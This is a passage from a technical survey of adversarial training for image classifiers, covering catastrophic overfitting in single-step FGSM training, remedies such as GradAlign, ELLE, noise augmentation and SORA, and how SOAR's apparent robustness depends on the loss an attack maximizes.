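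Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD and moving every perturbation to a corner before using it. Training only on corners reached 50.64%, and ordinary PGD training reached 50.48%. So a network can become robust without training on any point inside the cube, if the attack picks good corners.

They proposed that the random start works by shortening the perturbation. Each pixel starts at a uniformly random position between −ε and ε, moves by α, and stops if it reaches a face of the cube. Its mean squared displacement from the original value is

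ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

For α = 1.25ε, the square root of this is about 0.89ε, or 7/255 when ε is 8/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. Since the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, the random start should give a better estimate of the worst perturbation.

If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work equally well with no randomness at all. It did. The table shows accuracy under the same PGD attack when training stops early, before any collapse:

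| Training at ε = 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35% |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 45.60% |

A shorter step postpones the collapse to larger radii but does not prevent it. Without early stopping, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 works up to ε = 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255, but at 10/255 random-start training also ends with 0% accuracy under PGD. Early stopping preserves some robustness at larger radii, but less than training with a better attack does. At 16/255, random-start training with early stopping reaches 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, random-start training already collapses at 8/255.

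One of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet results doesn't fit the explanation that a random start makes collapse less likely by shortening the perturbations. At 6/255, random-start training collapsed after about three epochs and finished with 0.1% accuracy under PGD, while plain FGSM training did not collapse and reached 20.6%. They could not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this result may be due to chance.

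### How one filter can turn the gradient

Collapse can also occur in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at ε = 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four small filters, followed by a ReLU. The collapse occurred around epoch 6.

By then, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Its weights kept growing, while those of the other filters did not. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

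The filter changes the gradient by switching ReLUs on and off. On a clean image, its output was negative at most positions, so most of its ReLUs were off and contributed nothing to the gradient. Adding a little random noise turned nearly half of them on. For a network with one filter and equal outgoing weights, the cosine between the clean and noisy gradients is

(number of ReLUs on in both cases) / √(number on when clean × number on with noise)

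Suppose 4 of 100 ReLUs are on for the clean image and 50 are on for the noisy one, with 2 on in both cases. The cosine is 2/√200, or about 0.14. FGSM computes its direction from the 4 ReLUs that are on for the clean image, but the loss at the end of the step depends largely on ReLUs that were off for that image.

This experiment shows that one noise-sensitive filter can destroy local linearity. It doesn't show that removing the filter restores robustness, since no such result was reported. In the same paper, attempts to find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks failed.

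A theoretical result explains why FGSM training nevertheless starts well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a one-layer network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and patches, however large the cube is. The bound holds because random noise is equally likely to raise or lower a filter's output, so a ReLU that is on at the image stays on with probability at least one half. When ε is small compared with the pixel values, few outputs are close enough to zero for the noise to change their sign, so the bound approaches 1.

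Deep networks seem to behave similarly, since the ResNet-18's alignment was about 0.85 at the start of training. So FGSM is a good attack on an untrained network. But the theorem covers only random weights, so we can't use it to predict whether or when training will make the alignment fall.

### Penalizing changes in the gradient's direction

If lost alignment causes the collapse, then keeping the gradients aligned should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added this penalty, called GradAlign, to FGSM training:

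λ · (1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)))

Here η is a random point in the cube and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training still uses the full FGSM step. Alignment doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, so a network can't reduce the penalty by shrinking its loss.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results without early stopping, averaged over five runs. The attack is again PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

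| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| 2-step PGD | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| 2-step PGD + GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| 10-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

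GradAlign prevented the collapse at both radii. It also prevented it in training runs of up to 200 epochs and at a radius of 32/255, although clean accuracy at that radius was only 23.07%. At 16/255, robust accuracy was still 4.4 points below that of ten-step PGD training, so preventing the collapse doesn't make FGSM as good as a multi-step attack for training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD training worked at 8/255, although it had failed completely for Qin and colleagues. They attribute the difference mainly to the learning rate schedule and the attack's optimizer and step size. At 16/255, two-step training was unstable, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. The number of attack steps needed to avoid a collapse therefore depends on the radius and on details of training.

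AutoAttack gave lower accuracies but did not reveal gradient masking. At 8/255, accuracy was 44.54% for the GradAlign network and 42.80% for the random-start network, a drop of two to three points for each. At 16/255, the GradAlign network's accuracy was 20.56%.

They also combined FGSM training with two older penalties. At 16/255, a penalty on the size of the gradient gave an average accuracy of 13.64% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, so some runs probably collapsed. CURE, which penalizes the difference between two gradients, gave a steady 25.38%. Because the networks, the training attack and the radius were the same, this is fairly good evidence that the linearity of the loss matters separately from its slope.

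Training with GradAlign is about three times slower than plain FGSM training because it has to differentiate a gradient. It also doesn't help when plain FGSM training wouldn't collapse anyway. On ImageNet, at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM training did not collapse, and adding GradAlign changed accuracy under PGD by less than one percentage point.

### A cheaper test of straightness

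Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*, proposed a penalty called ELLE that uses only values of the loss. It takes two random points a and b in the cube and a random number t between 0 and 1, and compares the loss at a point between them with the same mixture of the losses at the ends:

( ℓ((1 − t)a + tb) − (1 − t)ℓ(a) − tℓ(b) )²

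If the loss is linear, the two agree and the penalty is zero. Computing it takes three forward passes through the network and no second derivatives. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H and d = b − a, the penalty equals

¼ t²(1 − t)² (dᵀHd)²

so ELLE penalizes curvature along a randomly chosen line. On the two-pixel surface its average is about 0.015κ², and training therefore has a reason to keep κ small.

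ELLE gets less information from each random draw than GradAlign does. Under the same quadratic approximation, the two gradients in GradAlign differ by the vector Hη, which has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image, while ELLE's penalty depends on only one number, dᵀHd, in which upward and downward curvature can cancel. Like CURE's penalty, ELLE's also shrinks if the whole loss shrinks.

Two later comparisons tested both methods with AutoAttack at 8/255. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each method, using a variant called ELLE-A, and recorded the training time. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports benchmark results for fast training methods, with standard deviations across runs.

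| Training | You and Lee, CIFAR-10 | Hours | Pan, CIFAR-10 | Pan, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.34% | 0.86 | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% |
| GradAlign | 45.75% | 3.02 | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% |
| ELLE | 43.52% | 0.97 | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% |
| Multi-step PGD | 48.33% | 2.34 | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | – | – | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% |

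ELLE took about a third as long as GradAlign but was less robust in both comparisons on CIFAR-10. Its average of 32.46% in the benchmark is misleading because the runs differed widely. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce the reported mean and standard deviation, so ELLE may match GradAlign when it works but occasionally fail to prevent a collapse. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ELLE did better than GradAlign (18.81% versus 17.87%).

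In You and Lee's measurements, GradAlign took longer than ten-step PGD training and produced a less robust model. There is little reason to use it in that setting, though it is still useful as evidence about what causes the collapse.

### Noise without a shorter step

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed parts of GradAlign to find out which one makes it effective. They first aligned the network's outputs on adversarial versions of a clean image and a noisy copy, instead of aligning the gradients. This roughly halved the training time and slightly improved robustness. They then dropped the alignment altogether and trained on FGSM examples made from noisy images.

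This noise augmentation needs no extra gradients and was as robust as GradAlign at 16/255. It reached 29.40% accuracy under PGD and 21.24% under AutoAttack, compared with the 28.88% and 20.56% reported for GradAlign.

Noise augmentation resembles a random start, but its gradient step is longer. With a random start, the noise and the gradient step share one budget of ε per pixel. Noise augmentation treats the noise as part of the image, and the attack then takes a full step of ε from there. The final image can therefore lie outside the ε-cube around the original image, and FGSM relies on its linear approximation over the full distance. A shorter step can't explain why noise augmentation works, although it may still explain why the random start works at 8/255.

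Niu and colleagues tried other ways of altering the training images, such as cutting out patches or blending two images. The resulting models all ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD, so more varied data is not enough to prevent the collapse. They conclude that noise helps by making the loss more linear.

The single-filter example suggests how this could happen. A Laplace filter responds strongly to noise, so a network that relies on one makes erratic predictions on noisy images, and training on such images discourages that reliance. On this account, sensitivity to noise is the underlying problem, and it makes FGSM fail by misaligning the gradients. But noise augmentation changes both noise sensitivity and gradient alignment, so its success doesn't show which matters more.

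A closely related method, N-FGSM, adds stronger noise than a random start does and doesn't clip the result to the cube. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.17% in the comparison by You and Lee and 47.77% in the benchmark that Pan used, close to GradAlign in both. But in *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that N-FGSM kept only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a set of medical images.

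### When the attack lowers the loss

An attack is meant to raise the loss, but an abnormal adversarial example has a lower loss than the original image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) closely links these examples to the onset of collapse. In random-start training at 16/255, which collapsed in the ninth epoch, training on abnormal examples further distorted the boundary between classes, and this distortion produced more abnormal examples. Lin proposes a regularizer, AAER, to suppress these examples.

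If the loss is linear, FGSM can't produce an abnormal example, because its step raises the loss by ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. Abnormal examples appear only after the loss has curved enough to cancel that whole predicted rise, which happens on the two-pixel surface once κ exceeds 1.1. They are therefore a symptom of lost linearity, but they could still speed up the collapse, because training on a point where the loss is already too low does not reduce the high loss elsewhere in the cube.

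The timing is consistent with this. Teymourian and colleagues tracked several warning signs during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The share of abnormal examples and ELLE's measure of non-linearity both rose after alignment fell.

Suppressing abnormal examples has had mixed results under AutoAttack. The table compares N-FGSM with and without AAER, using figures from Pan for the first three datasets and from Teymourian and colleagues for the other two. (The latter list the regularized method only as AAER, so its base attack may differ.)

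| Dataset | N-FGSM | With AAER |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.77% | 47.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.86% | 22.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 18.79% | 8.74% |
| ImageNet-100 | 15.52% | 17.18% |
| PathMNIST | 1.90% | 1.89% |

The Tiny-ImageNet result has a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so some runs probably collapsed. Poor tuning may be responsible, since Teymourian and colleagues warn that several fast methods need separate tuning for each dataset. But if abnormal examples were the main cause of collapse, suppressing them should have worked more consistently.

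### Adjusting the step to the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues varied the size of the FGSM step used to attack a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255. Its accuracy remained high under steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply under steps of 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network resists perturbations of some lengths but not others. We would expect this if the loss rises near the image and falls again before the distance used in training.

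Their method, SORA, adjusts the step size to the curvature. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with gradient g at the starting point, and let p = sign(g) be the FGSM direction. A step of α per pixel changes the loss by

α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

When pᵀHp is negative, the loss peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp) and then falls. The formula uses the Hessian only in the direction p, so comparing two gradients along that direction is enough. Adversarial training already computes the first gradient at the start of the step, and the weight update can provide the second, at the adversarial image, with little extra computation. The second gradient comes too late to change the current step, so SORA keeps a moving average of the curvature estimate and uses it for the next batch.

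On the two-pixel surface at κ = 2, ‖g‖₁ is 1.1 and pᵀHp is −4, so the best step is 0.275. That step raises the loss by 0.15, whereas a full step lowers it by 0.9. SORA still moves in the wrong direction and misses the maximum of 2.9, but it weakens the incentive to curve the surface. Raising κ by one unit lowers the training loss by only about 0.08, compared with 1 for a full step.

On PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with less than 2% for N-FGSM and AAER. Its lead was smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it reached 18.56% and AAER reached 17.18%. Removing the adaptive step on PathMNIST reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, so most of the benefit there seems to come from reacting to curvature.

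On CIFAR-10, by contrast, SORA chose the largest permitted step in all but a few early batches, so the loss surface apparently stayed linear enough without any adjustment. SORA also starts from a random point, gives every pixel its own random step size, and lets the perturbation leave the cube. Its success on this dataset is therefore better evidence for the benefit of random perturbations, as in noise augmentation, than for the benefit of correcting for curvature.

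### A bound that limits the reward

You and Lee changed the loss that training minimizes and left the attack alone. Write f(x) for the logits, Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) for the change the attack causes in them, and g_f for the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. Their quadratic upper bound is

ℓ(x) + Δᵀg_f + ¼‖Δ‖²

The cross-entropy at the perturbed image can't exceed this value. This follows from applying Taylor's theorem to the cross-entropy as a function of the logits instead of the pixels. For any network, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the logits has no eigenvalue above ½, and the second-order Taylor term halves this to give the factor ¼. The bound therefore holds even if the logits curve sharply as functions of the input.

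The bound also limits how much a network can reduce its loss through an abnormal example, because the quadratic term penalizes large changes in the logits even when they favour the correct class. Minimizing Δᵀg_f + ¼‖Δ‖² over all changes Δ gives −‖g_f‖². If the network assigns 0.9 to the correct class and 0.1 to one other class, this is −0.02. Ordinary adversarial training can reduce the loss on such an image from 0.105 to almost zero by making the attack raise the probability of the correct class, but under the bound the reduction is at most 0.02.

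The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 when You and Lee trained with the bound throughout:

| Training attack | Ordinary loss | Quadratic upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.34% | 38.48% |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| ELLE-A | 43.52% | 45.51% |
| GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| 10-step PGD | 48.33% | 49.91% |

Robustness improved for four of these five methods, usually with some loss of clean accuracy. You and Lee also found that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was generally smaller, and they suggest that the smoother surface explains the gain. But the bound directly penalizes changes in the logits, so it reduces the surface's slope as well as its curvature, and we can't separate the two effects here.

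These results are weak evidence about what causes the collapse. You and Lee kept the version of each network that did best under PGD on validation images, which can hide a collapse later in training. The bound also improved ten-step PGD training, where there was no collapse to prevent, so much of its benefit probably comes from something else. It made random-start training worse, which You and Lee attribute to random-start FGSM finding poor perturbations. Smoothing the loss around those, they argue, does little for the rest of the cube.

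### Weights that drift past the collapse

To look for the cause in the network's weights, Pan saved them every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, along with their exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A network using the averaged weights stayed at 44–46% under PGD throughout.

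Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, making new FGSM examples at every point. After the collapse, the model lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy along this path, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the end. Pan concludes that the training loss is nearly insensitive to movement in this direction. The random noise of training can therefore make the weights drift along it, and nothing corrects the drift.

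This seems to conflict with the view that training rewards a network for curving its loss surface. If FGSM accuracy doubles during a collapse, as in the run at the start of this section, the FGSM loss should fall noticeably. Label smoothing, which Pan's training protocol uses, may explain the discrepancy. It spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over the ten classes, so even a network that matches these targets exactly has a loss of about 1.4. A 7.5% change in the total loss can therefore be a much larger percentage of the loss above that minimum. The path is probably less flat than it looks, but Pan's finding that the loss is no lower at the end is still evidence against a strong reward for collapsing.

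The drift account still depends on linearity breaking down. The training loss does not reflect the change, but only because FGSM no longer finds the high-loss points in the cube. A stronger attack would have raised the loss along the same path, and training would then have pushed the weights back. Tramèr and colleagues described this degenerate minimum, and the path to it has now been measured.

Pan's finer measurements also show that the network lost linearity before it lost robustness. The cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. Teymourian and colleagues found the same order with a different measure. Once the attack stops working, the network is in effect training on clean images, which would explain why clean accuracy rises as robustness disappears. The loss of linearity therefore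 seems to be a cause of the loss of robustness, and GradAlign's success supports this. It is much less clear why the network loses linearity.

The collapse also took longer than records kept once per epoch suggest. About 16% of the previously robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. The network had usually classified these images by a small margin. A weak attack would have missed the collapse, because accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network.

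As a remedy, Pan proposes a guard that replaces the weights with their moving average whenever accuracy under PGD on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added it to a single-step method that penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and adversarial images. Without the guard, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, to 7.57% and 7.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. With it, none of the four collapsed, and their accuracy averaged 50.45%, about the same as multi-step PGD training with averaged weights.

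This comparison overstates how much the guard helped. The guard triggered in only one of the four guarded runs. The other seed that had collapsed without the guard did not collapse this time, even though the guard never triggered, probably because small changes to the code alter the random numbers used in training, as Pan notes. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD also stayed high on the validation images while it fell on the test images, so the guard would not have detected the collapse. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

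The guard also fails on plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the drift. It reached only 38.34% under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28% without it. Pan attributes this failure to the drift having a consistent direction, which lets the moving average eventually follow the weights. But a consistent direction is hard to reconcile with weights that wander under random noise. We would expect it if training does reward the network, at least slightly, for defeating its own attack.

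## SOAR, a second-order regularizer whose robustness depends on the attack loss

Ten-step PGD exposes the collapse of single-step training, but some other weak networks hold up under PGD however long it runs and fail only when the attack maximizes a different loss. One example was trained with SOAR, a regularizer that penalizes both the slope and the curvature of the loss, which Ma, Faghri and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Robustness through Regularization* (2020, revised 2021). Their CIFAR-10 network kept 56.06% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, but only 18.25% under one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

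### From the worst case to a penalty

SOAR starts from the same goal as adversarial training, which is to minimize the largest loss in each image's cube. Instead of searching for that loss, it replaces the loss surface with its second-order Taylor expansion and bounds the maximum of the expansion. With g for the gradient at the image and H for the Hessian, the quantity to bound is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

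The method's first-order version, FOAR, leaves out the curvature term. The maximum is then exactly ε‖g‖₁, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later penalized on ImageNet.

With the curvature term, the maximum over the cube is hard to compute. SOAR first combines the two terms by appending a 1 to the perturbation, δ′ = (δ, 1), and collecting the derivatives in one matrix:

M = [ H g ; gᵀ 1 ]

Multiplying out shows that δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ = ½ δ′ᵀMδ′ − ½. The bound then takes three steps:

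- Replace the cube with the smallest ball that contains it, which has radius √d·ε for an image with d inputs. The squared length of δ′ is then at most dε² + 1.
- Bound δ′ᵀMδ′ by this squared length times the largest eigenvalue of M, and bound the eigenvalue by the Frobenius norm of M.
- Estimate the Frobenius norm by multiplying M by random vectors z with standard normal entries.

The regularized loss is

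ℓ(x) + ½(dε² + 1) · average of ‖Mz‖ − ½

The only expensive part of Mz is a Hessian-vector product, which a difference of two gradients approximates, as in CURE.

The terms that the Taylor expansion leaves out can move the loss in either direction, so the expansion itself is not a bound. The later step of replacing the cube with the ball loosens the bound a good deal. On CIFAR-10 the ball has a radius of 1.74, so it contains images in which a single pixel changes by more than the whole brightness range. The linear term changes from ε‖g‖₁ to √d·ε‖g‖₂. The two are equal if every entry of the gradient has the same size, but the second is 55 times as large if only one entry is nonzero.

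The eigenvalue bound ignores that the last entry of δ′ is always 1. On a flat surface, where the loss can't rise, the bound still predicts a rise of dε²/2, or about 1.5. This is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. Using the Frobenius norm loosens the bound only a little if a few eigenvalues dominate, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for the input Hessian, but could again loosen it by a factor of about 55 if all the eigenvalues were equal.

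The last step errs in the opposite direction. The squared Frobenius norm equals the average of ‖Mz‖², but Ma and colleagues use the average of ‖Mz‖, which is at most the Frobenius norm by Jensen's inequality. It is about 20% too small when M has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and closer otherwise. The final formula is therefore not strictly an upper bound even on the Taylor expansion, although the slack in the other steps usually more than compensates.

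### A confident classifier looks flat

Ma and colleagues found in their analysis of logistic regression that when the classifier is correct and very confident about an input, the gradient and Hessian of the loss both vanish there, so SOAR's penalty has no effect. The looseness discussed above does not explain this failure.

For example, suppose a logistic classifier gets an image right, and the decision boundary is a Euclidean distance of 1 from the image. The logit at the image then equals the length of the weight vector w. Multiplying all the weights and the constant term by ten doesn't move the boundary or change any decision. The last two columns of the table compare the largest loss that the Taylor expansion predicts within a distance of 1.74 with the actual largest loss within that distance.

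| ‖w‖ | Gradient length | Curvature | Predicted worst loss | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 14.8 |

The expansion gives a rough but usable estimate at a weight length of 2, but it is off by seven orders of magnitude at a length of 20. This is because the loss at that length is almost flat at the image and then rises steeply near the boundary, and derivatives at the image contain almost no information about that rise.

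Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the classifier more confident. The curvature grows with the length of the weight vector up to about 2.4, then shrinks. Larger weights always lower the ordinary loss on a correctly classified image, which helps training get past this peak. After the peak, further growth lowers both the loss and the penalty without moving the decision boundary.

The flat surface doesn't necessarily stop an attack. The gradient of the logistic loss points in the same direction at both weight lengths, and FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it finds the same adversarial example in both cases. FGSM fails only at more extreme scales, where the computer rounds the gradient to zero. This happened in the CIFAR-10 model with saturated probabilities, where Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero.

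CURE is less prone to this failure than a penalty on the true Hessian because it compares gradients at two points a fixed distance apart. In the logistic example, its step of length 1.5 crosses the boundary. The two gradients then differ by about 1.2 when the weight vector has length 2 and by 20 when it has length 20, so the penalty grows as the model becomes more confident.

Ma and colleagues fixed the problem in a similar way, by evaluating SOAR's penalty at an adversarial point found with one gradient step. If the entries of w all have the same magnitude, a full step at 8/255 moves the image 1.74 towards the boundary, ending 0.74 beyond it. The gradient's length there is 1.6 for the smaller weight length and 20 for the larger one, so the penalty now discourages large weights.

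The fix makes the penalty depend on a single gradient step, whose direction depends on the network, and the networks that collapsed in single-step adversarial training had learned gradients that made this kind of step misleading. The fix also didn't remove the overconfidence, since the trained network's confidence on CIFAR-10 was still about 98%.

### Strong against one loss, weak against another

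The main CIFAR-10 results come from a ResNet-10, a small network, at ε = 8/255. The table adds each attack's objective, which matters more here than how well the attack optimizes it. The last column gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under AutoAttack's four components.

| Attack | What it tries to change | SOAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | Cross-entropy | 56.06% | – |
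| PGD, 20 steps, 50 restarts | Cross-entropy | 54.20% | – |
| Auto-PGD | Cross-entropy | 53.40% | 41.57% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | Difference of logits ratio | 18.25% | 38.99% |
| Targeted FAB | Distance to the boundary | 20.22% | 39.68% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | Gap between logits | 35.94% | 47.84% |
| SimBA (no gradients) | Probability of the correct class | 68.57% | – |

In the first three rows, fifty restarts took fifty times as much computation as one run and lowered accuracy by less than two points, and Auto-PGD found slightly more adversarial examples. An evaluator who saw only these results would reasonably conclude that the search had converged at about 53% accuracy.

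Changing the attack loss lowered SOAR's accuracy by another 35 points and reversed the ranking of the two networks. SOAR led adversarial training by 11.8 points under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but trailed it by 20.7 points under the targeted version.

The adversarially trained network behaves as a network with informative gradients should. Its accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks are within 2.6 points of each other, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is the weakest of the four. On the SOAR network, however, Square Attack reduces accuracy by 17.5 points more than gradient ascent on the cross-entropy does.

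### Converging on a correctly classified image

More steps and restarts help an attack find a higher value of its chosen loss, which is useful only if a high loss means a wrong answer. An attacker wants a misclassification, but the classification error is either 0 or 1 and gives gradient methods no slope to follow, so attacks maximize a smooth substitute. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) points out that even the input that maximizes such a substitute may not be an adversarial example.

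As an example of this mismatch, suppose a ten-class classifier gives 10.9% to the correct class at image A and 9.9% to each of the others. At image B, it gives 49% to the correct class and 51% to one wrong class. The cross-entropy is 2.2 at A and 0.7 at B, so an attack that maximizes it selects A over B, even though only B is misclassified.

The difference of logits ratio ranks these two images correctly. For an image with correct class y, it is

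−(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

It lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive when the classifier is wrong. At A it is −1, its minimum, because all the wrong classes are tied, and at B it is positive. Croce and Hein note that the denominator favours points where the highest wrong-class logit is close to the correct class's logit and the third-highest logit is well below both, which pushes the search towards changing the decision. The targeted version uses the logit of a chosen class t in the numerator and the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator.

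A network that is 98% confident is unlikely to assign nearly equal probabilities to all ten classes very often, so images like A are probably not the main reason for SOAR's results. Its confidence could matter in another way. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

sum over wrong classes i of p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Each wrong class contributes its own direction to the attack, weighted by its current probability. If two wrong classes have logits that differ by 1, their weights differ by a factor of 2.7. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises this factor to about 22,000, so the attack in effect follows only the direction of the leading wrong class. As in the LLR comparisons, it can then miss a class that is easier to reach. Restarts don't help if the same class leads at most starting points.

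*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attack can also converge on a correctly classified image when there are only two classes. (Its first author is Xingjun Ma; the SOAR paper's is Avery Ma.) An attack can narrow the gap between two logits by lowering the correct one or raising the wrong one. If these require opposite changes to the image, the attack follows the larger gradient, even if that doesn't cause a misclassification.

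Their example has a single input, which the attacker can move from 0 to anywhere between −2 and 2. To illustrate it with our own numbers, let the correct logit be 3 − x. Let the wrong logit be 1 − 0.5x for x above −1, and let it rise by 5 for each further unit to the left. Moving right lowers the correct logit faster than the wrong one, so the attack goes to x = 2. There the correct logit is 1 and the wrong logit is 0, so the classifier is still right. At x = −2 they are 5 and 6.5, so the classifier is wrong. Both logits have usable gradients throughout, and an attack that followed only the wrong logit would have gone left and succeeded.

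More steps don't help here, because the attack is already at the edge of its range. A random restart works if it lands left of −1, which happens a quarter of the time. But if ten pixels each had to start in the correct quarter of their range, a random start would succeed about once in a million attempts, so fifty restarts would almost certainly fail.

Ma, Huang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. On four of the defences they examined, PGD succeeded more often when it only raised the highest wrong logit than when it attacked the full gap between logits. Attacking the cross-entropy gave nearly the same result as only lowering the correct logit. On one CIFAR-10 image they plotted, the gap stayed flat in the direction that lowers the correct logit and closed quickly in the opposite direction. The attack could therefore succeed by raising the correct logit.

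SOAR's results would fit this explanation as well as the previous one. The table doesn't distinguish them because the most successful attack differs from the others in both its loss and its use of targets. Croce and Hein report the two changes separately for one of those four defences, sensible adversarial training. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the difference of logits ratio lowered accuracy from 56.64% to 48.41%, and adding targets lowered it further to 35.93%. On the SOAR network, the untargeted Square Attack accounts for 17.5 of the 35 points, so the choice of target can't be the only problem.

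### Is it masking?

Ma and colleagues reported the AutoAttack results themselves and considered several explanations, including that SOAR overfits to adversarial examples generated using the cross-entropy loss and that the network masks its gradients to some extent.

The first explanation is plausible, since both the penalty and the single step that chooses where to apply it come from the cross-entropy. Training therefore never directly addresses adversarial examples that only another loss would find. But standard adversarial training also relies on the cross-entropy, and its accuracy fell by only 2.6 points when the attack used a different loss. If overfitting to the loss is the cause, either the single-step search or the penalty itself makes it worse.

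Whether this network masks its gradients depends partly on how masking is defined. The two most damaging attacks, targeted Auto-PGD and FAB, both follow gradients, so the gradients of the network's logits are useful to an attacker. Only the way the cross-entropy combines them is misleading. In the model with saturated probabilities, by contrast, the gradient vanished, and in the trained Inception v3 the surface bent sharply near the image. An evaluator who relies on the cross-entropy will overestimate robustness in all three cases.

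Ma and colleagues maintain that SOAR's robustness is not entirely an effect of masking, citing the gains that remain at a radius of 4/255. This argument is reasonable, because a network that moved many adversarial examples beyond 4/255 but not beyond 8/255 would do better at the smaller radius and still fail at the larger one. The 18.25% at 8/255 also suggests some real robustness, since ordinary training leaves close to 0%. But the combined result of the four attacks may be lower.

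An appendix to the paper adds checks for gradient masking, but standard checks are weak evidence here. Ma, Huang and colleagues warn that tests designed for obfuscated gradients don't detect imbalanced gradients. Those tests check for gradients that are missing, random or less useful than no gradient, but an imbalanced network can have smooth gradients that steadily raise the loss.

Gradient-free attacks give conflicting evidence about whether the SOAR model's gradients are reliable. PGD left 56.06% accuracy. SimBA, which changes the image in one random direction at a time and keeps a change if it lowers the probability of the correct class, left 68.57%, which suggests the gradients are sound. Square Attack left 35.94%, which suggests PGD missed a weakness. The two gradient-free attacks differ in several ways, one of which is that SimBA's objective is equivalent to the cross-entropy while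 Square Attack's is the gap between logits. A gradient-free attack may therefore miss the same weakness as PGD if it optimizes the same quantity.

Another test limited the perturbation to a Euclidean ball of radius 1.74 instead of the cube defined by a per-pixel limit. The attack reduced the SOAR network's accuracy to 0.97%. This shows that the network's gradients can still guide an attack when the attacker has more room. The test doesn't measure robustness in the cube, because most of the ball lies outside it. But SOAR's derivation uses a ball of the same radius, so the penalty did not keep the loss low throughout the region it was meant to cover.

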